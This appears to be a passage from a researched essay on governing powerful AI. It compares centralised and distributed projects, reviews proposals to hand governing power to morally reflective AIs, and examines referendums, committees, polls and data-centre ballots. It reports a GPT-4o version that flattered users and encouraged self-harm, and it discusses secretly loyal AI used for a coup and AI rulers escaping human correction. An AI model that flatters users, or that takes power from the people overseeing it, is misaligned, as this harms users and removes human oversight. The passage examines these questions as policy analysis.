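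Merging the companies could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. It would pool the companies' computing chips and might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to stop and work on safety at a critical moment. If the lead grew from six months to ten, for example, the project could pause for eight months and still finish first. But China might pool its own chips in response and cut the lead to five months. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might provoke China to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the project's leaders had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, they would also find it politically harder to pause.

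Merging the companies into one project would concentrate power. The project would command more resources than any one company, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less capable AI. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since they would have to share one president's attention. Forethought thinks this would make a coup easier. For example, someone could train the systems to be secretly loyal to one person, and there would be no rival laboratory to notice.

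Good design could reduce these dangers. The project might have to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law might forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But the note points out that these limits would depend on policy, and that the project could abandon them more easily than companies can ignore their competitors.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on securing them, and it could probably use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Hadshar and Davidson expect that the model weights would be more difficult to steal but that thieves would also make a greater effort to steal them.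 The added difficulty would be more likely to stop a criminal group than China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest reason to keep trying.

They tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They expect China to speed up in response, and they think the American government could regulate and protect several companies. They also say that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. In a good version of central control, one project might carry out only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then give private companies access to models nearly as capable as its best. In a good version of the alternative, several companies would need a central body's approval to train much more capable models, which is itself a limited kind of central control.

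The conclusion would change if protecting model weights required a single project, if regulation failed to slow the race between companies, or if China could not keep up. It would also change if someone found a reliable way to prevent a merged project from abusing its power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and a reader who thought it much higher might accept more risk of dictatorship to reduce that chance.

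Events since 2024 have weakened one part of their case. They assumed the government could and would regulate several companies, but the accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Still, some laboratories have paused training and called on the industry to slow down, so competition has not prevented all restraint.

Some people favour merging now because they think it will happen anyway. Training runs are becoming more expensive, but two projects could each make a profit if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train. Governments can also get involved through contracts, without merging projects. The more serious possibility is that one company's AI speeds up the company's research so much that nobody can catch up. Anthropic says in the filing for its share sale that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies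 wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power behind its best one. This would preserve competition but put dangerous models in more hands, which Bostrom warns against.

### An international project or authority

A project that included several countries might avoid some of these problems. In 2025, Hadshar and William MacAskill proposed Intelsat as a model, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Members received votes according to their investment, and the United States began with a majority. The United States might join a similar AGI project if it were promised the largest share, and the project could still give other countries some influence and a reason not to build their own.

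The number of votes a country holds can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three countries have 51, 30 and 19 votes. If a simple majority is enough, the first country decides everything. If a decision needs 60 votes, the first country still has a veto but must persuade at least one of the others. The smaller countries would gain much more from the higher threshold than from a few extra votes.

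In the same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement for an authority that would prevent superintelligence instead of building it. The institute, a nonprofit, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it soon. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used in training and inspected large clusters of chips. This proposal follows more directly from Bostrom's argument, because it would restrain every laboratory instead of adding another. It would also concentrate less power, because inspectors who can only halt work cannot use superintelligence themselves. But it would hold only as long as both countries preferred mutual restraint to a race, and people who want the technology's medical benefits would have to wait.

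A third proposal combines an international project with rule by AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests that a project with many stakeholders could build the systems that will eventually make most important decisions. The participants would vote mainly on the character of the AI that succeeds them. This would be their most consequential vote, because later majorities might not be able to reverse it.

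### AI soldiers, presidents and delegates

Handover takes central control furthest, because AI systems would make governing decisions themselves. Its supporters want those systems to serve human interests. They reject successionism, the view that AI should take over even at humanity's expense.

The writer Scott Alexander defended handover in October 2026. He compares the state to a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that a city will let AI collect rubbish if it does so better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander's first choice for the near future is a global pause, which he thinks probably won't happen.

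In Alexander's most modest arrangement, AI soldiers are loyal to democracy. A president who commanded an obedient robot army could seize power without persuading any human soldiers. If three officials had to approve every order, they could seize power together. Alexander considers requiring the approval of 51% of voters, each with a private digital key, but doubts that anyone would build such a system. He would therefore train the soldiers to value democracy. This is already a handover, because the state would ultimately depend on what the AI systems valued. It now depends in much the same way on what human soldiers believe, but the dependence on AI would be more permanent.

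Even if the soldiers were loyal to democracy, they would have to choose whom to obey when institutions disagreed about what it requires. For example, a court might annul an election and the legislature might declare that the court had exceeded its powers. The people who trained the soldiers would have influenced their choice years before. A human army might split, which gives both sides a reason to compromise, but a million copies of one model would probably all make the same choice.

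Honest soldiers might still protect a bad government, so Alexander then imagines an AI president. After a constitutional amendment, a perfectly aligned future version of Claude runs against four human politicians. It cannot lie, has no ambitions, knows when to defer to the public, and agrees with the voter more than any of its rivals do. Alexander asks whether the voter would still reject it, and notes that most people would rather dispute the premises than answer. Disputing them is reasonable, because voters in a real election could not observe perfect alignment, and a dishonest candidate might seem just as good as an honest one. Voters could remove the AI president after four years, but only if a president far more persuasive than any human could still lose an election.

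His third arrangement is a parliament of AI delegates. Elected representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, and citizens who vote directly on laws lack the time to study them. Alexander imagines a Californian ballot measure that gives one cent to ending homelessness and, in a clause near the end, $10 billion to an interest group. In his parliament, each citizen would train a delegate, perhaps by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a favourite columnist. The delegate would vote as that citizen would after studying the law and spending thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's delegates. Citizens could overrule their delegates at any time.

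This is closer to democracy than to rule by a single authority, as long as people can overrule their delegates in practice. It would be most useful where people vote badly because they lack time or information, but it would not remove disagreement about values. If delegates faithfully represented an electorate with a majority cycle over whether to ban, license or freely allow powerful models, their parliament would have the same cycle. Delegates could trade votes across many issues far faster than people can, which might produce compromises that a single vote would miss. But whoever designs the predictions of what people would think has some power over the result, as with coherent extrapolated volition.

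### The case for morally reflective AI

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, would go further than using delegates to represent people's present values. The blogger argues that most high-stakes decisions should eventually go to AI systems that study moral arguments and change their values when they find good reasons to. Such systems could be more virtuous than people, because developers can choose their character, while evolution did not select human character for virtue. They could also make hard decisions better and respond to dangers that move too quickly for human institutions.

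The case for moral reflection depends on how bad a mistake could be. Total utilitarians count any extra happy life as an improvement, while some other philosophers think an extra life makes the world better only if its quality is above some critical level. A future that total utilitarians consider ideal might contain vast numbers of people below that level, and those other philosophers could consider it worse than a future with no one in it. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people would ignore surprising moral advice even from a much wiser adviser, just as most of them already ignore the suffering of wild animals. They might also ignore the suffering of digital minds, conscious AI systems that could eventually far outnumber humans.

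The essay compares three futures. In the best, AI systems discover the correct values and act on them. In the second, which the essay recommends if no values are objectively correct, AI systems find a compromise that weights each moral theory by the share of people who would accept it after careful thought. In the third, people carry on much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second future would have less than 10% of the value of the best, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second.

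These guesses make handover look attractive even if it is unlikely to succeed. If the best future is worth 100, the unguided one is worth less than 1, so a 2% chance of the best future would be worth more, as long as failure produced nothing worse than an empty universe. But if a failed handover could be as bad as the best future is good, the chance of success would have to be slightly above 50% for handover to be worthwhile. The decision therefore depends mainly on how likely and how bad failure would be, and the essay estimates neither.

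It sets conditions for handing over control. People should have strong evidence beforehand that the systems have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, hold stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and don't want to lock in their current values. The systems should first prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then advise people on larger ones. If the handover comes early, a legal procedure should allow humans to take back control.

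Philosophical skill may be the hardest of these to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers. But a benchmark needs agreed answers, and philosophers do not agree about population ethics. Philosophers could judge whether a system reasons carefully, though careful reasoners can still reach opposite conclusions.

### Power without a check

People who fear central control usually start, as Cotton-Barratt does, with the danger that power will corrupt its holders or attract the wrong people. Defenders of handing power to AI can reply that AI systems need not have human ambitions. But someone has to train those systems, and a reader commenting on an essay in Forethought's newsletter objected that whoever can rewrite an AI ruler controls every institution at once. The author replied that systems under such control would not be virtuous, so the proposal would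 not apply to them. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous systems, wait for the handover, and then alter them.

The objection is strong, because the reply only restates a condition that the company could meet on the day of the handover and break the next day. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests giving power only to plans that the leading companies' models agree on, with outside investigators watching for collusion. This would help if one company tampered with its own model, but it would help less if the models shared blind spots.

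Laws against tampering also need someone able to enforce them. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball recalls that Madison questioned whether written limits alone could hold back people who wanted more power. Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could survive advanced AI, doubts that such limits will hold if rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation. An AI ruler trained to welcome correction would not have to be forced to accept it, but that again relies on the ruler's character. The legal procedure for taking back control could also stop working in practice. People who spend twenty years only reviewing an AI system's plans may lose the ability to make their own, and nobody would notice while the system was working well.

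### Good decisions and the right to make them

Some people might object to central control even if none of these dangers came about and the authority governed wisely forever. In a *New York Times* essay, Ezra Klein asks whether Americans would press a button that made China the world's overwhelmingly dominant power in return for cheap energy, new medicines and more wealth than they had ever had. They could never take control back. Someone who believed every promise might still refuse, because they wanted to help shape their country's future as well as live comfortably in it.

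Amodei takes a similar view of AI government. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees thought humans should safely hand over authority to AI, and the company disputed this portrayal. Amodei replied that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts, he would not give up self-determination for efficiency. He does not object in principle to AI systems that drive cars or design drugs.

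*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the philosopher David Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. A doctor may know which treatment would help a patient without being entitled to impose it. Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, offers a test more favourable to rule by experts: an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it than by deciding for themselves. People would need to be able to judge the authority's record, but not to understand its reasoning.

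Rost tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability of people to correct it, freedom from domination, a limited scope, and resilience. The authority fails four of them. Better design could fix two of these failures, but Rost thinks the other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the authority's reasons and would permanently lack the power to contest its decisions. The failures also make one another worse. If nobody can understand a decision, auditors cannot judge it, citizens cannot contest it, and nobody knows when to switch the system off. Rost's standard is demanding, since failing any one requirement rules out a proposal, and existing institutions do not meet all six perfectly.

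Bentham's Bulldog answers that a vote may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. Nobody thinks the public must approve each cancer treatment, and countries don't let children vote. If future digital minds will outnumber humans, keeping all power with humans would exclude far more beings than handing power to AI would. Giving those minds political rights might be the fairest way to hand over power. Humans could keep the solar system and govern it as they liked, while AI systems decided how to use the distant galaxies that few people care about.

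The essay also compares a human veto over a wiser AI to an amateur's veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The comparison works when everyone agrees on the goal and the only question is how to reach it. In chess, the rules define winning, and Carlsen's results show that he is better at it. No similar record could show that an AI system had chosen the right balance between animal welfare and human freedom, because people disagree about what would count as success. For the same reason, a good record of running companies or curing diseases would be weak evidence that a system should settle conflicts of values.

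Dividing space is a better answer to people who care mainly about their own lives, because they would keep control of what matters most to them. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that humans should decide what happens to the galaxies, or that digital minds cannot suffer and so should not vote.

Supporters of handover also reply that humans may lose control whatever they intend. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not the company's, Ball imagines a firm whose AI systems do nearly everything better without people. Its owners would have to step back or lose to competitors whose owners did, and the same pressure would spread through the economy. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that people should choose a good handover before they drift into a bad one. In thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to handover he knows of is at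 least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

Ball draws the opposite conclusion from the same fear and wants humans to stay in charge, but his remedies may also involve central control. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of a lecture he gave in October 2026, reports that he considered restricting information about advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It warns that the result could be a government-run monopoly at everyone else's expense. To stop every company from handing power to AI, a central body would have to monitor laboratories and chips closely, and the public would have to trust it not to use the systems it had forbidden to everyone else.

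## How votes, panels and markets have decided on real technologies

Several democracies have had to decide about technologies that many citizens thought were wrong or too dangerous to use. Austria and Sweden held referendums on nuclear power, and Britain asked a committee to recommend limits on embryo research. Voters, officials and shoppers all helped make decisions about genetically modified crops. Enough time has passed to see which of these decisions lasted.

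### Nuclear power in Austria and Sweden

Austria had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when it held a referendum on 5 November 1978. Parliament had passed a law that would let the station start up, and voters decided whether the law should take effect. They rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and the reactor never ran. Parliament then forbade nuclear power stations unless another referendum allowed them, and in 1999 it put a ban into the constitution.

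It is hard to say what the voters rejected, because the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost. That gave his opponents a reason to vote against a power station they might otherwise have accepted. The result would have reversed if about 15,000 people had changed sides. Kreisky stayed on and won the 1979 election with a larger majority. The decision probably lasted because of later events, especially the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, which made it much harder to argue for reopening the question.

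Sweden held its referendum on 23 March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. Six reactors were running, and six more were finished or under construction. The political parties offered voters three options, called lines:

| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | Use up to twelve reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allows | 18.9% |
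| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with energy saving and public ownership of large power stations | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Start no more reactors and close the six in use within ten years | 38.7% |

The other 3.3% of votes were blank. Nobody could vote to keep nuclear power permanently, so about 97% of voters formally supported a phase-out, and we cannot tell from the result how many of them wanted one. Lines 1 and 2 had the same text on the front of the ballot paper. The Social Democrats added further demands on the back of Line 2's, so they did not have to campaign for the same option as the conservatives.

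Splitting the slower phase-out into two options nearly put Line 3 first. If one in a hundred of Line 2's supporters had switched to Line 3, Line 3 would have won the most votes, even though more than 57% of voters would still have preferred to use all twelve reactors. The referendum was only advisory, and each camp could interpret the result as majority support for its position.

Parliament chose 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, although that date had not been on the ballot. Sweden started up all twelve reactors, dropped the 2010 deadline in 1997 and closed its first large reactor two years later. In 2010 parliament voted to allow replacements for old reactors, and in 2023 it removed the limit on the number of reactors. Six of the twelve still run. So the expansion that 58% of voters supported took place, but the complete phase-out that 97% nominally supported did not. This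 doesn't necessarily mean that politicians ignored the public, since many Swedes came to value nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. But because every option on the ballot was a phase-out, the vote was a weak guide to what people would support once they had other choices.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, which raised the question of what researchers should be allowed to do with human embryos in a laboratory. Some people thought an embryo had the moral status of a person from fertilisation, while others thought research on infertility and inherited disease justified using early embryos. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of 16, including doctors, lawyers and a theologian, under the philosopher Mary Warnock.

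The Warnock committee's 1984 report recommended letting licensed researchers study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to go further. At about 15 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body will form, and by then it can rarely split into twins. This gave the limit a biological rationale, but biology could not show that an embryo began to matter morally on that day. Warnock later defended the number partly on the grounds that everyone can count to 14.

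The members never agreed on principle. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee backed creating them by only nine votes to seven. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents used up the time available. Five years later, after a long campaign by scientists and patients, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 adopted the 14-day limit and created an authority to license and inspect laboratories.

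The limit has lasted for more than three decades, and other countries have copied it. The committee helped by turning a dispute about whether to permit research into one about how long to permit it, because people can compromise on a number of days. The law gave researchers legal certainty, and it gave their critics inspections and criminal penalties for breaking the rules. Someone who believed that every embryo was a person had still lost, because in their view killing one on the thirteenth day was no better than killing one on the fifteenth. They accepted the law as the result of a fair vote, or as the best result available. That kind of acceptance is closer to the truce Rawls described than to his overlapping consensus.

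The compromise was also easy for researchers to keep, because nobody could grow a human embryo in the laboratory for close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams reported reaching 12 or 13. Pressure to relax the limit then increased, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. A limit on the computing power used to train an AI model would also replace a question of principle with a number. But it would affect the leading companies immediately, so the British case gives little reason to expect them to accept it as easily as researchers accepted the 14-day limit.

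### Modified crops and the supermarket shelf

Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered directly, divided people over safety, nature and the power of large seed companies. In 2003, before deciding whether to allow commercial planting, the British government paid for a national debate called *GM Nation?*. An independent board ran it. About 20,000 people came to more than 600 meetings, and some 37,000 returned questionnaires. Of those who returned them, 54% said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and 86% were unhappy about eating GM food.

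People who attend an open meeting about crops usually have strong opinions already, so the board also convened 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met twice in ten small groups, with two weeks in between to find out more. They were less hostile than people at the open meetings and saw more possible benefits, particularly in medicine and for poor countries, but they became more worried about the risks as they learned more. This suggests that public opposition was real but weaker than it appeared at the open meetings.

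The debate did not bind the government. In March 2004 ministers declined to ban all GM crops and approved one variety of maize, subject to conditions. Three weeks later its maker, Bayer, withdrew it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially.

By then, shoppers and supermarkets had done much to settle the matter. In 1996 two British chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than the same amount of ordinary purée, and sold well at first. After public alarm about GM food grew in 1998 and 1999, the big chains removed GM ingredients from their own brands one after another, though no law required them to, and the purée disappeared from sale. A farmer allowed to grow GM maize for food would have had few British buyers.

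The market produced something close to a collective ban, although labels were supposed to let each shopper decide. Shops found it easier to drop GM ingredients than to stock two versions of everything, so customers who had liked the cheaper purée lost it. The market also responded mainly to what labels showed. Since 2004, European Union rules have required a label on food made from GM crops, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate them. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and most shoppers cannot tell which products come from those animals.

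On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, against the advice of the government and parliament. Citizens had put the proposal on the ballot by collecting signatures, and it won 55.7% of the vote and a majority in every canton. Parliament has since extended the ban several times, most recently to 2030.

The Swiss proposal's narrow scope probably helped it pass. In 1998 two thirds of voters had rejected a broader measure that would have banned GM animals and patents on modified organisms as well as the release of GM crops. The 2005 measure exempted research and allowed imports of approved GM food. As in Britain, supermarkets decided whether to sell the imports, and the leading chains chose not to. Because the ban had an end date, supporters of GM crops could accept it as a delay, and parliament had to reconsider it each time it expired.

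### What a handful of cases can establish

These cases cannot prove that referendums, committees or labels generally work. People remember them partly because they ended in clear decisions, and a fair test would also include forgotten debates and committees whose compromises collapsed. We also can't know how Austria would have voted without Kreisky's hint, or how Britain's GM debate would have gone if mad cow disease hadn't recently led the public to distrust official assurances about food. Even a decision that lasts may be wrong. Austria later built a coal-fired power station near Zwentendorf, and the pollution from it counts against the decision, however fair the vote was.

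The Austrian case is enough to show that voters can stop an expensive technology after it has been built, and the British case is enough to show that a legal limit can last even when people disagree on principle. Whether the same could happen with AI depends on how similar its situation is to those of earlier technologies. Officials could see a reactor or a field of maize, and each country could decide for itself without much affecting the others.

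### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Americans have not voted on powerful AI, so polls are the main evidence of what they want. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were in favour. Days later a poll of 2,064 adults for Politico found that only 48% wanted to pause development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports.

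Some of the difference comes from people who did not take a side. Without them, support is 73% in the first poll and 61% in the second. The questions also differed, since Data for Progress asked whether people supported a particular proposal, while Politico offered continued development as an alternative. Also, the first poll covered likely voters, while the second covered all adults.

Politico's poll also found that about 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. They may have made the value judgment that the benefits were worth the danger, but they may instead have expected other countries to continue anyway or been unsure what a pause would achieve.

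The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how they chose between three policies, two at a time:

| Choice | For the first | For the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

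The ban would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation, with 63% choosing the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. A politician could truthfully cite either figure as the share of voters who would choose a ban. The Data for Progress poll named no alternative to its proposal and left people to imagine what would happen otherwise, so the 68% support it found does not show that a ban was their first choice.

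These majorities also form a consistent ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, so they show no sign of the cycle that can arise between banning, licensing and freely allowing powerful models. A cycle might still appear if the options were more specific, because "mandatory standards" could mean a simple safety test or a licence that regulators almost never grant. The institute is a policy group and recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, which is another reason for caution about the exact percentages.

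In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That sounds much like the ban that only 21% chose over standards. Respondents may have expected standards to achieve the same thing, or may have found it easy to agree when they had no alternative to choose. Mentioning prominent supporters in a question can also make a proposal seem more credible. In 2023, YouGov found 69% support for a six-month pause after beginning its question with the statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one.

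Polls with different wordings find that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% think development is too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) finds that people want to slow development but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats care more about the environment.

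Voters agree less about who should oversee AI than about how carefully to develop it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development over rapid advancement. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three public authorities had 61% between them, so the industry's lead doesn't show that voters preferred self-regulation. Support for public oversight was divided among similar options, as it was between Sweden's two similar lines. Six months later, when the AI Policy Institute offered only two choices, 62% chose government-led safety standards and 24% chose company-led ones.

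### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The proposal in the Data for Progress poll is now a bill in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office) and introduced it on 23 September (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, press release in the Orlando Advocate). The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. It would also permanently make building superintelligence a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

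The bill may cover more than people imagine when a pollster asks about superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only equalled people could therefore be illegal. Some people who told a pollster they opposed machines far more intelligent than humans might think this goes too far, while others might think it a sensible safety margin.

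The bill has been introduced but still has to pass both chambers. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans controlled. The sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it becomes law by early January 2027.

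President Trump could also veto it. The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," though he seems to use the word as a new name for AI in general. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which 68% support in a poll does not guarantee.

### The data-centre ballots

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. Other counts differ, some because they were made earlier. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports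 33 restrictive measures passed out of 45 by the morning after the vote, when six more seemed likely to pass and five places had reported no results.

Most of the measures were not complete bans. Despite its headline, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six complete bans by the day after the vote. The most common measure in the Midwest capped a facility's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Some measures applied for only 180 days. One in Kansas set a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

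Citizens had more control over these ballot questions than Swedish voters had in 1980. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. It quotes an opposition group, which estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, money did not decide the result. But citizens' initiatives tend to appear where opponents have organised, so the opponents' wins in 40 of 41 votes do not mean nearly every American town would vote the same way.

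The voters were mainly deciding about their own surroundings. In Ohio, which had more measures than any other state, people worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive dealings by officials, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Angela Huffman, who opposed a project in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she was not against AI in general (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). People may object to a data centre next door even if they hope for superintelligence, or welcome one for the jobs and tax revenue even if they fear it.

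National surveys also suggest that whether people oppose local data centres is a separate question from what they think of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 percentage points to 61% between early 2026 and a later survey, while broader opinions of AI stayed stable. The two still overlap. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% would if its AI systems had to meet safety standards and there were job protections such as retraining. Neither condition would lower electricity bills, so some opposition to data centres seems to come from concern about AI itself.

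The votes may not slow AI development much. WVXU expects projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned, and companies can look for sites elsewhere. National Law Review notes that existing data centres could become more valuable because they would face less new competition. The campaign could have a greater effect if it succeeded statewide. Organisers in Ohio are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment against large data centres, which they hope to put on the ballot in 2027.

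### A citizens' assembly on AI in Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days deliberating about AI. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers invited people at 7,000 randomly selected addresses to answer a survey, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend. The organisers drew the 40 from these by a weighted lottery, which was meant to make the group match the population as closely as possible.

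The lottery could not fully correct for who had volunteered. People on the political right made up 11.2% of survey respondents who gave their political position, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the assembly. The members still held a wide range of political views. They heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, chose five themes by discussion and voting, and agreed on 20 proposals. The proposals included a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

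The members had more control over the agenda than voters in a referendum, but they rarely had to choose between competing goods. Many proposals were for new spending on research, education or social activities, with no indication of what the country should give up to pay for it. None of the 20 proposals would ban or pause the development of superintelligence, although 63% of those surveyed beforehand were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, however, the members opposed letting AI make decisions in their place.

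The organisers may also have influenced the result without intending to. A professor from the AI centre gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day, and one proposal asks for lasting funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. The members trusted the process, rating EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and left with a more favourable opinion of AI. However, an assembly with different lecturers might have made different proposals.

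The assembly could not make law, and it has had little visible effect on policy so far. The final report, which the centre published in February 2026, presents the proposals as a basis for further discussion and says the organisers will look for ways to bring them into later debates. It mentions no promise by the Swiss government or parliament to adopt any of the proposals or to explain a refusal.

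## Which decisions can be left to each group and which bind everyone

Disagreement about values is a reason to decentralise control over AI only if one group's choice leaves the others free to choose differently. When an Ohio town votes against a data centre, the next town can still approve one, whereas a single rule for both would overrule one of them. But suppose half a country wants a certain model to exist and the other half wants nobody to build it. If each half can do as it likes, the supporters will build the model and the opponents will get nothing they wanted.

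A decision is separable if each group can choose for itself without imposing the result on others, and shared if everyone must live with one outcome. Most decisions about AI lie somewhere in between. We can judge where a decision falls by asking what options remain for people who wanted a different outcome. We also have to decide whether to count people's preferences about each other's private choices, since those preferences produce the conflict in Sen's theorem on rights.

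### From an assistant's tone to superintelligence

| Decision | Who can choose separately | How the choice affects others |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant's tone and moral advice | Each user | Very little, unless the advice leads the user to harm someone |
| Use of AI in schools | Each school or district | Parents within a school disagree, and pupils from different schools compete |
| Police surveillance | Each city or country | Cameras record opponents and visitors too |
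| Release of open weights | Each developer, but only if the model is fairly harmless | Anyone can use the copies, and nobody can recall them |
| Building superintelligence | Nobody | Its effects would reach people who wanted no part in it |

Decisions about an AI model's tone can be left to each user only if users have a choice of versions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to an earlier version, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When a company gives everyone the same version, it decides the tone for all of them, even though each user could have chosen their own. Even if users could choose, there would be a case for forbidding any version from encouraging self-harm, because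 someone in a crisis is badly placed to pick a better assistant.

If one school lets pupils use AI for coursework, other schools can still forbid it, but pupils from both will apply for the same university places. If coursework written with AI earned higher marks, the stricter schools would come under pressure to allow it too. A common rule on AI in graded work could relieve that pressure and still leave schools free to teach differently.

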